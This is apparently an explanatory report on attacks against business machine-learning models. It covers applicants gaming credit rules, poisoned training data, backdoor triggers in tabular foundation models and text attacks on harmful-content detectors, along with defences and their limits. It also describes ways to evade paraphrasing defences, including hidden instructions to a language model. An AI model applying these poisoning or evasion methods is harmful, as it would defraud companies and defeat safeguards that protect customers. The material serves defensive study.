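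Shrivastava and colleagues study the opposite case, in which people who improve a feature become as likely to succeed as those who already had the higher value. Suppose a lender would require savings of £1,000 if nobody adapted, and applicants are willing to add up to £500 to get a loan. If they only borrow the extra money for show, the lender should require £1,500, which only people with at least £1,000 of their own would find worth reaching. If they really save it and become safer borrowers, the best cut-off lies between £1,000 and £1,500. This is because applicants who just reach a £1,000 cut-off are barely good enough, while a £1,500 cut-off gives people with slightly less than £1,000 no reason to save, although saving would have made them good borrowers.

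The paper also finds that the anti-gaming rule is a better substitute for the ideal rule than a rule that ignores how people respond. This helps a company that cannot tell how much of the change is real, but the finding assumes that improvement works as it does in the model. Savers may repay because they are careful people, in which case someone who saves once to pass a test won't become equally reliable. The experiments used synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so they don't show whether real people who raised a score became better risks. A lender could find out by comparing the later defaults of borrowers who recently raised their balance with those of borrowers who had held the same balance for years.

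### Who pays for a stricter rule

A stricter cut-off gives some honest applicants a reason to manipulate their data, as in the example of the invented lender. Manipulation can be expensive for them even when everyone has the same costs and the company still approves the right people. In Shrivastava and colleagues' model, someone just above the old cut-off has to spend almost as much as approval is worth.

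If lowering one's apparent risk is harder for some applicants than for others, some of these people lose the loan. Suppose the invented lender has moved its cut-off from 20% to 15.3%, and two applicants each have a true risk of 17.5%. One can lower the log-odds by 0.325, which is more than enough to get the loan. The other has a verified salary and no relative to borrow from, so can lower them by only 0.1, to an apparent risk of 16.1%. The lender refuses the second applicant, although both are equally good borrowers and would have qualified under the old cut-off.

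Such differences appear to be real, since people with better technical skills found manipulation easier in the Kenyan estimates. But the main results give only the average error, which doesn't show whether the robust rules shifted mistakes onto less skilled participants. A company that tightens its rule should compare refusal rates across groups among customers who turned out, or probably would have turned out, to be good risks. Lowering the weight on a feature that only some people can change may be fairer than moving the cut-off for everyone.

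A rule can also change what manipulation costs in later years. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of US colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Similarly, if a lender weights bank balances heavily, other firms might start offering applicants short-term loans to inflate their balances.

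Alhanouti and colleagues model two years of decisions. The company knows what manipulation costs people this year but has only a range of possible costs for next year, which depends on the rule it chooses now. Their method plans for the worst case in that range. In simulations, it made more mistakes in the first year in exchange for fewer in the second, and it reduced the total loss partly by making later manipulation more expensive. These results also come from synthetic and semi-synthetic data, the latter built on college admission statistics and costs. To use the method, a lender would have to know its applicants' current manipulation costs and estimate how its rule would change them.

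## Protecting the training data

A company that retrains its model on recent cases lets the people behind those cases influence the next version. An attacker who poisons the training data with false records may cause the model to keep making the same mistake, without having to evade it again in every case. Attackers rarely need to break in, because the company collects these records through its customer channels.

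### How outsiders get into the data

Email providers learn from users who report messages as spam or "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Gmail faced at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Reviews, ratings and clicks are also open to manipulation. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app stores' rankings. A model that learned from those ratings would have treated them as customers' opinions. A seller can pay for clicks on a product to mislead a shop's recommendation model.

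When a company buys data, it also depends on the seller's checks. The loan fraud ring sentenced in Houston removed debts from credit bureau files. If the ring's customers later defaulted, lenders that trained their next models on those files would see defaults among people whose histories looked clean, and those models would give missed payments too little weight.

A model's own decisions can contaminate the data too. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused ones would have. A card issuer that records every blocked payment as fraud trains the next model to repeat the current one's mistakes. Approving a small random sample of the cases the model would refuse reveals some of the missing outcomes, but causes a few extra losses.

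### How missed fraud trains the next model

Banks generally treat a payment as legitimate if nobody disputes it, so unnoticed frauds enter the training data as legitimate payments. Suppose a bank's model estimates that the risk of fraud in a payment to a new payee rises by 2 percentage points for every €100. The bank blocks payments with a risk above 10%, which means those over €500. Its training data contain 1,000 payments of about €450, of which 90 (9%) are known frauds.

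A gang now makes 250 payments of €450 that nobody reports. The next training set has 1,250 payments of €450 but still only 90 known frauds, a rate of 7.2%. A model fitted to these payments estimates 1.6 percentage points of fraud risk for every €100, so the bank approves payments of up to €625, and the gang can start stealing €600 at a time. In a large bank's data, 250 payments might change little, but a model that compares each payment with the customer's own history could go wrong after far fewer.

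In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated this process. Their attacker infects customers' devices, watches how the customers spend and builds a copy of the bank's detector. The attacker then submits only frauds that the copy accepts. If the real detector accepts them too, the bank adds them to its training set as legitimate payments, and the attacker can gradually raise the amounts. The attacker never needs access to the training data because the bank labels every payment itself.

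Attackers with full knowledge of the detector went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million from 30 victims. The detector caught those with partial or no knowledge 55% to 91% of the time, but they still stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, in attacks lasting up to about two months. Attackers would have stolen some of that money through evasion even if the bank had never retrained. The frauds were synthetic, added to two datasets of real bank payments, so the sums are only a rough guide to what criminals could steal.

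### What attackers want and what access they need

| Aim | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change one decision | Add records that closely resemble the case but have the wrong label | A few labelled records, and knowledge of the case |
| Make the model unreliable | Give wrong labels to many records, or add misleading ones | Usually a larger share of the data |
| Plant a trigger | Add records that share an unusual marker and the label the attacker wants | Control of features and labels, and later the ability to submit a case with the marker |

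Wrong labels can be hard to spot because, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, the records themselves contain nothing strange. Some attackers don't need to choose the labels. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to sell watches and first sends a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words learns to treat these words as harmless, and later accepts a sales pitch that uses them in a different order.

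### The SpamBayes experiments

Barreno, Nelson and other researchers poisoned the spam filter SpamBayes in experiments first published in 2008. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and combines these scores to judge a message. The attackers wanted the filter to block legitimate mail, either to make users switch it off or to stop a competitor from receiving orders. They sent emails full of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labelled these emails as spam, which raised the spam scores of the words in them.

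The attackers controlled 1% of the training mail, or about ten messages in an inbox of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of legitimate messages that the filter still recognised, before and after the researchers added a defence. In the last row, the attacker wants to block one particular message and knows every word in it.

| Attack | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 |
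| Words from an English dictionary | 66 | 95 |
| Common words from online forums | 47 | 95 |
| Every possible word | 4.6 | 95 |
| The words of one target message | 0 | 21 |

The defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without each new message and compares the results on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the message causes unusually many errors, it is left out of the training data. This removed every dictionary email, but no more than a quarter of the emails aimed at a single message, because those rarely affected results on the quiz set.

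The defence also threw out about 3% of harmless messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower. Barreno and colleagues warn that it could reject the first examples of a new type of spam, which are the ones a filter most needs to learn from.

### Recent results on tables

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called hub poisoning, which flips the labels of the rows that lie closest on average to the other rows. Across 49 datasets, TabPFN's average accuracy fell from 0.854 to 0.828, and XGBoost's, with the same poisoned rows, fell from 0.828 to 0.782. The paper argues that foundation models are especially sensitive to this attack because they lost more accuracy than a small neural network did. But XGBoost lost more than either, so switching back to boosted trees wouldn't help.

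An attacker who wants to change only one decision can have a much larger effect with far less poisoned data. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, copied a case exactly, gave the copy the wrong label and added it to the training rows, or to a foundation model's context. The data had at most 2,400 rows. Across 30 datasets, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the true label reversed almost none. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions reversed on two of the datasets.

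| Model | Credit, one copy | Credit, three copies | Card fraud, one copy | Card fraud, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 3 | 90 | 55 | 100 |
| TabPFN | 15 | 73 | 63 | 100 |
| Random forest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CatBoost | 20 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 3 | 4 | 28 |

The card results come from only 30 payments, 25 of them legitimate, so they mostly show that an attacker can get a legitimate payment blocked. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker can get a fraudulent one approved.

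The random forest, an ensemble of 100 trees, was the easiest model to fool, although Skillicorn recommends ensembles because they resist manipulation. This is because each tree keeps splitting until every end point holds only one label. Each tree also trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time, so most of the trees train on the false copy. In those trees, the target case has the same features as the copy, so it reaches the same end point and gets the wrong label. Requiring at least 20 rows at each end point would stop a single copy from deciding a tree's vote.

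Widespread mislabelling can harm a logistic regression more than a random forest. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points, but that of a random forest by less than one. A logistic regression fits all the data with one formula, so a single false record barely changes it, but many can. A company therefore needs to know which attack it is guarding against before it can choose the safer model.

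Attackers can also plant a trigger by changing only a few rows. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, added a trigger to 10 of the 2,000 context rows in data on network intrusions and labelled those rows harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of malicious connections with the trigger as harmless, and TabICL did so for 99.7%. The main trigger set some features to ten standard deviations above average, which a simple range check would catch. The trigger never worked on XGBoost, but only because the researchers trained it on clean data, so the result doesn't show that trees resist triggers.

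The evidence on insurance is less clear. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes an experiment on 1,000,000 insurance records. A survey, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), reports that the share of frauds caught in this experiment fell from 88% to 47% after the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, but the 2025 paper says they flipped 5% of the fraud labels. If 1% of the records were fraudulent, that would be 500 wrong labels rather than 50,000. Such a large fall is much easier to believe with 50,000 wrong labels.

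### Recording where data came from

A company can log where each training record came from, when it arrived, and who or what labeled it. If the company discovers an attack, it can then remove the affected records and retrain the model. It should also restrict who can add or overwrite records.

These records matter even more for a foundation model that reads its context from a table in daily use. An employee who enters the outcomes of past loans could apply for a loan, add a copy of the application marked as repaid, and delete the copy after the decision. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the context used for each prediction, which may also deter insiders.

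A complete history doesn't make a record true. A fraudulent payment sent from a customer's own phone has a perfectly normal origin.

### Limiting each source's influence

Bursztein suggests capping the number of training examples each user can contribute. Suppose a shop trains its review filter on customers' reports. A thousand honest customers send two reports each, and a dishonest seller's ten accounts send 300 each. Without a cap, the seller supplies 3,000 of the 5,000 reports.

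| Rule | Honest reports | Seller's reports | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| At most five per account | 2,000 | 50 | 2.4% |

The seller would need 600 accounts to get back to 60%. The cap's strength therefore depends on how much an account costs, and Bursztein notes that criminals openly trade accounts. Counting only reports from customers with a verified purchase would make each account more expensive.

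A softer rule gives an account's second report half the weight of its first, its third report one third of that weight, and so on. The seller's 300 reports per account then count as about 6.3, and the seller's share is 4%. This rule keeps some of the information from honest people who report a lot.

Neither rule stops an attack that needs only one or a few records, like Alparslan's.

### Waiting for labels

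A bank can wait before it labels an undisputed payment legitimate. Suppose customers report half of all missed frauds within 30 days and 95% within 90 days. Waiting 90 days instead of 30 would then cut the share of missed frauds that enter the training data as legitimate from 50% to 5%. In Paladini and colleagues' simulations, attackers without full knowledge lasted about two months at most, so a 90-day wait would probably have prevented the poisoning, though not the thefts that evaded the original model.

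However, the model learns about new behaviour three months late. The bank could use confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the supposedly legitimate payments, but the newest data would then contain too high a proportion of frauds, which the bank would have to correct for in training.

Waiting doesn't help with frauds that customers never notice. It is also less practical for loans, since a fraudulent borrower can make the first few repayments to look reliable.

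### Testing a new model before release

Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of carefully checked normal cases and known attacks, which every new model must handle correctly before release. Outsiders must not be able to add to it. The company can also run the old and new models on the same live cases and investigate where they disagree. An attacker who poisons the data slowly may cause only a tiny change each week, so it is also worth comparing the new model with one from several months ago.

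Overall accuracy is a poor test for poisoning, as it is for evasion. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of models that recognise vehicles by sound, researchers relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data. The model then mistook 96% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because only about 3% of the recordings were of trucks. A company should therefore check separately how many frauds the new model catches.

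Even that won't reveal a planted trigger unless the test data contain it. In Nassiri and colleagues' experiment, both foundation models still classified over 99.8% of ordinary connections correctly when a fifth of the context was poisoned. Attacks on single decisions are just as hard to detect. Alparslan's copies changed the average AUC on other cases by at most 0.001.

A model with a constantly changing context has no release date on which to run such a test. The company can instead search the context for exact copies of each new case before making a prediction. In Alparslan's experiments, this search found every false copy, but it also flagged 2% of ordinary cases on average and 29% in one dataset. An attacker could avoid detection by changing the copy slightly.

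### Training methods and guarantees

Paladini and colleagues defend their detector with a form of adversarial training. They alter legitimate payments to imitate a careful thief, find the ones the detector misses, and add them to the training data labelled as fraud. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this usually cut the stolen amount by 32% to 96%, and sometimes stopped the theft completely. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and one type of detector sometimes did worse with the defence. Methods that search for outliers did not significantly improve results, because the false records resemble the victim's normal payments.

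Other methods can prove that a limited amount of poisoning will not change a decision. One way is to divide the training data into 50 parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If a fixed rule puts all records from one account into the same part, each account can influence only one model. Suppose 40 models vote to block a payment and 10 to approve it. An attacker would have to change at least 15 votes to prevent a majority for blocking, which takes at least 15 accounts.

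When fraud is rare, providing the guarantee leaves each model with few frauds to learn from. The European card data contain 492 frauds, or about ten per model. The guarantee also does not ensure that the original decision was right.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a method that considers many versions of the full training set, each with randomly flipped labels, and chooses the prediction that most versions support. A large enough majority proves that a certain number of additional wrong labels could not change the prediction. The paper reports such guarantees for up to 500 wrong labels among 60,000 images of digits, or 0.8%. The guarantees cover only changed labels, so they don't protect against an attacker who adds new records, as a thief does with every undetected payment.

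## Design frameworks that combine testing and hardening

Researchers in information systems, a field that studies how organisations use technology, have tried to combine testing and hardening in design frameworks. A design framework has a theory of the problem, principles drawn from that theory, a working system that follows the principles, and a test of the system. The three frameworks described here all produced systems that judge text, so a company whose models score data in tables has to work out which parts it can use.

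### From a theory to a tested system

*Design Principles for Robust Fraud Detection* (Siering, Muntermann and Grčar, 2021) explains the method in detail. Researchers borrow a "kernel theory", often from another field, that helps explain the problem. They also ask the people who will use the system what it must do. They derive general principles from the theory and these requirements, then turn each principle into specific features of a working system. If the system fails its test, they revise the earlier steps. They aim for a solution that is good enough, not necessarily the best possible.

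The theory matters to a defender because no test covers every attack. A system that has withstood four attacks may fail against a fifth. But if the theory correctly explains why attackers would lose more than they gain by changing something, it also applies to attacks nobody has tried. A good test result doesn't prove the theory, because the system may have withstood the attacks for some other reason.

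### How people attack text

A message has no equivalent of a tenth of a standard deviation. What limits the attacker is that readers must still understand the message. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, distinguish three levels of attack:

- Character attacks misspell words or replace letters with ones from other alphabets that look the same.
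- Word attacks replace words with synonyms.
- Sentence attacks rewrite the text. For example, "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today".

An attacker can choose which words to change by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the model's score changes. Attacks on text vary widely in how much damage they do. Chai and colleagues cite work by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma, who used look-alike and invisible characters to cut a hate speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. They also cite Przybyła, whose language model rewrote misinformation and fooled a detector in only 15.7% of attempts. The studies used different data and detectors, so they don't show which attack is more dangerous.

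Spelling correction undoes many character attacks but doesn't undo swaps to common synonyms or rewritten sentences. Using several detectors doesn't guarantee safety either. Jin and colleagues prepared messages that fooled one neural network every time, and the same messages fooled two other types of network 85% and 90% of the time.

### Li and Chai's framework

Li and Chai's *Assessing and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Predictive Analytics* (2022) starts from technology threat avoidance theory, which Liang and Xue proposed in 2009 to explain how computer users respond to dangers such as spyware. People first judge how likely a threat is to affect them and how bad it would be. If they feel threatened, they judge the available safeguards by how well they work, what they cost and whether they are easy enough to use. They adopt a safeguard if they find a suitable one, and otherwise may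 cope by denying the danger.

The framework has two stages, assessing robustness and then enhancing it. These match the theory's two rounds of judgement, and a tester can measure most of what each one requires:

| Judgement in the theory | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| How likely is harm? | The share of cases that are attacks, and how many of them succeed |
| How bad would it be? | The cost of each successful attack |
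| How well would the safeguard work? | The fall in successful attacks after hardening |
| What would it cost? | Lost accuracy, computing time and development |
| Could we use it? | Whether staff can build and maintain the hardened model |

The first four rows are much the same as the inputs to Raff and colleagues' break-even rule. The theory is about why people protect themselves, not why a defence works. It supports testing a model before hardening it, but gives no reason to prefer one kind of detector to another.

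Li and Chai's working system, ARText, combines three defences. It trains several types of model, such as neural networks and logistic regression, each on a different sample of the messages. It applies adversarial training to each model, then takes a vote among their predictions.

Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose an attack fools each of five models 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools a majority only 16% of the time. If the same messages fool all five, the attack still succeeds 30% of the time. Training the models on different samples is meant to make their mistakes less alike, but Jin and colleagues' results show that even quite different networks can share mistakes.

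Li and Chai tested their framework on detecting spam reviews and spam emails. They included most common text classifiers and used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. In the assessment stage, according to Chai and colleagues, a character attack called DeepWordBug cut the F1 score of one neural network from 82% to 44%. F1 combines precision and recall:

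F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a filter that catches 82 of every 100 spam messages and wrongly flags 18 legitimate ones has an F1 of 82%. If spammers then alter their messages and F1 falls to 44% with the same number of false alarms, the filter is catching only about 33 of every 100 spam messages.

Li and Chai report that the framework significantly improved robustness on both tasks. They also worked on the 2025 paper, which rebuilt ARText with newer language models and tested it on other kinds of text. Results for both systems appear below.

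### Features that fraudsters need to keep

Siering and colleagues studied "pump and dump" fraud, in which someone buys a cheap stock, recommends it widely to push up the price, and sells. Their project included universities, financial institutions and technology companies, with a market supervisor on its advisory board. The experts first asked for a system that could process large numbers of documents and pick out suspicious ones for people to examine. Only after seeing an initial design did they point out that fraudsters would change their writing once they knew about the system. The final design follows three principles:

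1. Use theories of what makes the fraud effective to decide which features to look for.
2. Process and classify documents automatically.
3. Anticipate the fraudsters' countermeasures.

The first principle provides the main defence. Research on marketing and investors suggests that a recommendation sells a stock better if it is informative, easy to read and positive. A fraudster can easily drop a suspicious word, but making the message duller or harder to read would make it less likely to sell the stock.

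The researchers measured these qualities in seven ways. One is polarity, the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by their total. A text with seven positive words and three negative ones scores 0.4. Polarity averaged 0.43 in the suspicious recommendations and 0.12 in the reliable ones. The suspicious texts were also easier to read and had higher entropy, a measure of how varied their words are.

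The data consisted of 896 suspicious recommendations and 2,088 analyst reports from Dow Jones Newswires. Siering and colleagues compared five classifiers:

| Classifier | How it decides | Accuracy | Reliable documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Individual words | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| B | The seven measures | 83.6% | 17.7% |
| C | Words and measures in one model | 98.8% | 1.1% |
| D | Flags a document if either A or B does | 87.5% | 17.8% |
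| E | Uses A, but applies B to documents that A only narrowly passes | 98.7% | 1.9% |

They then simulated a fraudster who knows the weight classifier A gives every word. The fraudster uses these weights to rank the words in a document from most to least suspicious, and replaces a chosen percentage from the top of the list. Each word is replaced with its least suspicious synonym according to A's weights, provided that a positive word stays positive.

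Once the fraudster replaced 30% of the words on this scale, B was more accurate than A. For its accuracy to fall that far, A must have missed roughly half of the suspicious documents or more. C was more robust than A or B, and D and E were more robust still. With its usual setting, E's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the best classifier's at every level of attack.

The simulation favours B, because it assumes that the fraudster preserves the document's tone, changes only single words, and knows nothing about B or the rule that combines the two classifiers. A's score is positive for suspicious documents and negative for innocent ones, and E applies B only when that score is between −0.5 and 0. A fraudster who lowers a document's score from 0.8 to −0.6 therefore avoids B. Siering and colleagues argue that lowering a score that far would take too much rewriting. That was a reasonable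 assumption when fraudsters had to replace words by hand, but a language model can now rewrite the whole document. D does not have this weakness, but it would flag more than one in six reliable documents.

There are also reasons to be cautious about classifier A's near-perfect accuracy. The suspicious documents were paid promotions and the reliable ones came from a news agency, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the agency's style. The most influential words in classifier C included "fitch", "moodys" and "eur". The researchers got similar results when they repeated the test with articles from Yahoo! Finance, which reduces this concern. However, although the publishers of the suspicious documents admitted being paid, nobody had established that each promotion was a fraud.

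### Scoring several versions of the same message

Chai and colleagues rely on a different limit on the attacker, who must preserve the meaning of a message. Their framework works in three steps:

1. A language model paraphrases the incoming text several times. The researchers used an open Llama model, because many others refuse to process harmful content.
2. A detector scores the original and every paraphrase.
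3. The system averages the scores and compares the average with the cut-off.

Paraphrasing often removes the attacker's changes. In one example, the attacker misspelt "women" in a hateful sentence, and all five paraphrases corrected it. The framework assumes that the detector would have caught the message before the attacker altered it, and that it usually classifies other wordings of the same message correctly.

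The full system, ARHOCD, uses five detectors, each a language model trained to classify text. Each detector scores the original message and five paraphrases, producing 30 scores per message. ARHOCD gives less weight to a detector whose scores vary a lot between paraphrases, and to a paraphrase on which the detectors disagree. A small neural network trained on labelled messages then adjusts the weights. The detectors and this network undergo adversarial training in turn. They use separate data because detectors look misleadingly reliable on messages they have already seen.

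The network is necessary because consistency is a poor sign of accuracy. For each detector,

average squared error = variance of its scores + (average score − correct answer)²

A consistently wrong detector has a low variance but a large error. In one of the paper's examples, a detector gave all six versions of a hateful post scores between 0.06 and 0.36, where 1 means certainly hateful. Its scores varied almost as little as those of the best detector, so the two would have had about equal starting weights. The complete system still classified the post correctly, with a weighted average of 0.63.

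### Results on harmful posts

The researchers tested the system on three datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Texts | Harmful | Texts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | Online comments, for hate speech | 998 | 44% | 100 |
| PHEME | Tweets about news events, for rumours | 6,425 | 37% | 643 |
| White Supremacist | Sentences from an extremist forum | 10,319 | 12% | 1,032 |

The experiments used four attacks. DeepWordBug changes characters, TFAdjusted substitutes synonyms, TREPAT rewrites text with a language model, and ExplainDrive finds the most influential parts of a text and changes them at several levels. The first experiment tested the paraphrasing step without ARHOCD's special weights or training. The table shows what percentage of attacks on the rumour data succeeded.

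| Defence | Characters | Synonyms | Rewriting | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, no defence | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| One detector, adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| One detector, text cleaned by a language model | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| One detector, averaged over paraphrases | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| ARText, five detectors | 24.2 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
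| Five detectors, averaged over paraphrases | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Most of the improvement for a single detector came from simply having a language model rewrite the text. Averaging over several paraphrases reduced the worst result only from 34.5% to 31.9%, and it did worse than a single cleaned version against rewriting attacks. Adversarial training alone helped surprisingly little, even against the three attacks used in training.

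The new method, which combines five detectors with paraphrasing, had a lower worst result than ARText on all three datasets. The gap was about seven percentage points on rumours and hate speech but less than two on the extremist forum, where the new method still let through 31% of the most successful attacks.

The second experiment tested the full system, with its weights and adversarial training. On the rumour data, the three types of attack used in training succeeded 10.6% of the time, while ExplainDrive, which was not used in training, succeeded 13.2% of the time. The researchers compare the 13.2% with 15.4% for what they call the best rival, but their results include a rival at 14.2%. That rival is the language model that cleans the text, which they had also given five detectors and adversarial training. The full system's advantage against ExplainDrive is therefore about one percentage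 point.

Removing parts of the system shows which ones matter most. With only one of the detectors, BERT, ExplainDrive's success rate rose to 30.7%. Without adversarial training, it rose to 16.8%. Replacing the elaborate weights with fixed ones raised it only to 14.8%, so a company could start with the simpler version and lose little protection.

Some of these successes would not help a real attacker. The researchers averaged the separate success rates for harmful and harmless texts, so half of the figure depends on attacks that make harmless posts look harmful, which someone spreading hate speech has no reason to attempt. The main results also cover only performance under attack, so a platform would need to check how many ordinary posts the system wrongly removes.

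### Did the attacker know about the defence?

Chai and colleagues say they assume attackers know the details of the detector. In the second experiment, however, every defence faced the same altered posts, so the attacker could not have adapted them to each defence. An attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could paraphrase each draft with the same open Llama model and submit only a message whose paraphrases also got low scores. Coded language might achieve this, since a faithful paraphrase may keep the code. An attacker could also hide instructions to the language model inside a post. None of the four attacks uses either method.

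*TabularBench* left out other kinds of defence because of this weakness. Paraphrasing may hold up better, but a convincing test would let the attacker see the whole system's final score and keep trying.

### Running costs

For each post, the language model writes five paraphrases and the detectors produce 30 scores. The paper reports running times of 2.2 to 2.7 seconds on the rumour and extremist data and describes the system as practical. If these are times per post, as seems likely, a site with a million posts a day would need about 29 copies of the system running continuously. That may be affordable for a shop that can hold a review for a few seconds before publishing it, but a card issuer has to respond much faster. Either could save money by paraphrasing only messages that score near the cut-off, but that would create the same kind of gap as in Siering and colleagues' classifier E.

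### What the mathematical guarantee is worth

Chai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that their framework classifies a message correctly:

chance of a correct decision ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

Here N is the number of paraphrases, σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the cut-off. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance that an average misses its expected value by at least δ to the variance of the average divided by δ². If the expected score is on the correct side of the cut-off, the average causes a mistake only if it misses by at least δ. The variance of an average of N + 1 independent scores is σ²/(N + 1), which gives the formula.

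With σ² = 0.04, δ = 0.2 and nine paraphrases, the guarantee is 1 − 0.04/(10 × 0.04), or 90%. But the scores are unlikely to be independent, because one detector judges several versions of one message. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the guarantee becomes

1 − σ²(1 + Nρ) / ((N + 1)δ²)

The table shows the difference that a correlation of 0.5 makes.

| Versions scored, including the original | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 |
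|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

With correlated scores, even unlimited paraphrasing can't raise the guarantee above 50% in this example. Adding detectors doesn't solve the problem if their scores are also correlated. The paper's formula for several detectors gives a guarantee of 97% for five detectors and six versions of the message, but a correlation of 0.5 between all 30 scores reduces it to 48%. These guarantees are lower limits, so the system may do much better in practice. In the paper's tests, performance did improve with more paraphrases and detectors.

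A more serious problem is the assumption that the expected score is on the correct side of the cut-off. Chai and colleagues justify this assumption by assuming that the detector does better than random guessing. But a detector can be right about most messages and still misjudge every wording of one of them, as the detector did when it scored all six versions of the hateful post below 0.4. Averaging the scores of more versions then makes the wrong decision more certain. The proof also gives the attacker's own text the same expected score as its paraphrases, although the attacker chose that text because it scores unusually low.

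### What a company that scores tables can reuse

| | Li and Chai | Siering and colleagues | Chai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Assessing and then hardening text classifiers | Choosing features and combining classifiers to detect fraud | Hardening detectors against many kinds of text attack |
| Why it should work | Several varied models are harder to fool than one | Some changes would spoil the fraud | A paraphrase keeps the meaning but loses the attacker's changes |
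| Whether the attacker knew the defence | Not in the 2025 accuracy test, where every defence faced the same altered posts | Knew the word weights only | Assumed to, but faced with the same altered posts as the other defences |
| Use for tables | The order of work, varied models and adversarial training | The choice of features and the second check | Separate data for training the weights, and paraphrasing for text fields |

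Paraphrasing doesn't work on the numbers in a table. Rewording a disguised threat can reveal it because the threat is still in the text. But an application that states an income of £36,000 contains no trace of the true figure of £30,000, and slightly different versions of the record would also overstate the income. Paraphrasing could help with written parts of a case, though, such as a customer's review or an explanation of what a loan is for.

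Siering and colleagues' first principle is easier to transfer. It adds lost profit to the inventory of what each change costs an attacker, because a change that is free to make can still reduce the attacker's gains. A thief using a stolen card in an online shop usually wants goods that are easy to resell, delivered somewhere the thief can collect them. Avoiding such orders might fool the shop's model, but it would also make the theft less profitable. The type of goods and the delivery address therefore deserve more weight than features a thief can change without losing anything, such as the time of the order.

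Their second check could also reduce the harm that a stricter cut-off does to honest applicants. Instead of refusing everyone with a default risk between 15.3% and 20%, the invented lender could ask those applicants for a payslip, or score them with a second model that uses only verified features. The applicant who overstates income by £5,900 would face this check. One who overstates it by a little over £14,000 would score below 15.3% and avoid it, so the lender would also need to check some applicants below that threshold.

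ARText's combination of varied models and adversarial training would in principle work on tabular data, but *FraudBench*'s ensemble apparently failed, which suggests that using varied models may not be enough on its own. A company that combines models should test the whole system against attacks, including any second check and the rule that decides when to apply it.

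## Checks, monitoring and accountability around the model

A lender can catch a false income by asking for a payslip, but not by changing its formula. Raff and colleagues prefer such measures to robust models for most companies, but acknowledge that the measures can make a service more awkward to use. Most of this inconvenience falls on honest customers, who make up nearly all of the customer base.

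### Verifying the inputs that decide a case

The invented lender can recalculate each score with a cautious figure for income, say £15,000, and ask for a payslip only if it would then reject the application. At that income, an applicant with an average balance of £3,000 and no missed payments has log-odds of −0.60 − 0.60 − 0.75 = −1.95, a 12% chance of default, so the lender can approve the loan without checking. The applicant with one missed payment and a £1,000 balance has log-odds of −0.55, so any approval would depend on the stated income.

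The lender ignores the stated figure when it decides whom to check, so this rule also catches people who exaggerate wildly. A check only on applicants who score close to the cut-off could miss them. However, people who earn less than £15,000 can still claim up to that amount unnoticed.

Honest applicants have to find the documents, and some who are self-employed or paid in cash may have nothing suitable. Documents can also be forged, so confirmation from the employer or the bank is better evidence.

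Raff and colleagues also suggest adding barriers before the model makes a prediction, such as requiring a credit card at sign-up, and adding a few hand-written rules that are hard to get around. For example, a lender could pay loans only into an account in the applicant's verified name, though this would inconvenience someone who recently married and changed their name. Almeida warns that writing a new rule for every trick makes a large system brittle and hard to maintain. A company should therefore use only a few such rules and base them on facts that an attacker cannot easily change.

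### Replacing self-reported features

Almeida suggests replacing a figure the customer supplies with an older one from a trusted source. A lender might use last year's income from tax records, if it has access to them. An applicant whose pay has since risen from £30,000 to £36,000 would be refused a loan that the new salary justifies.

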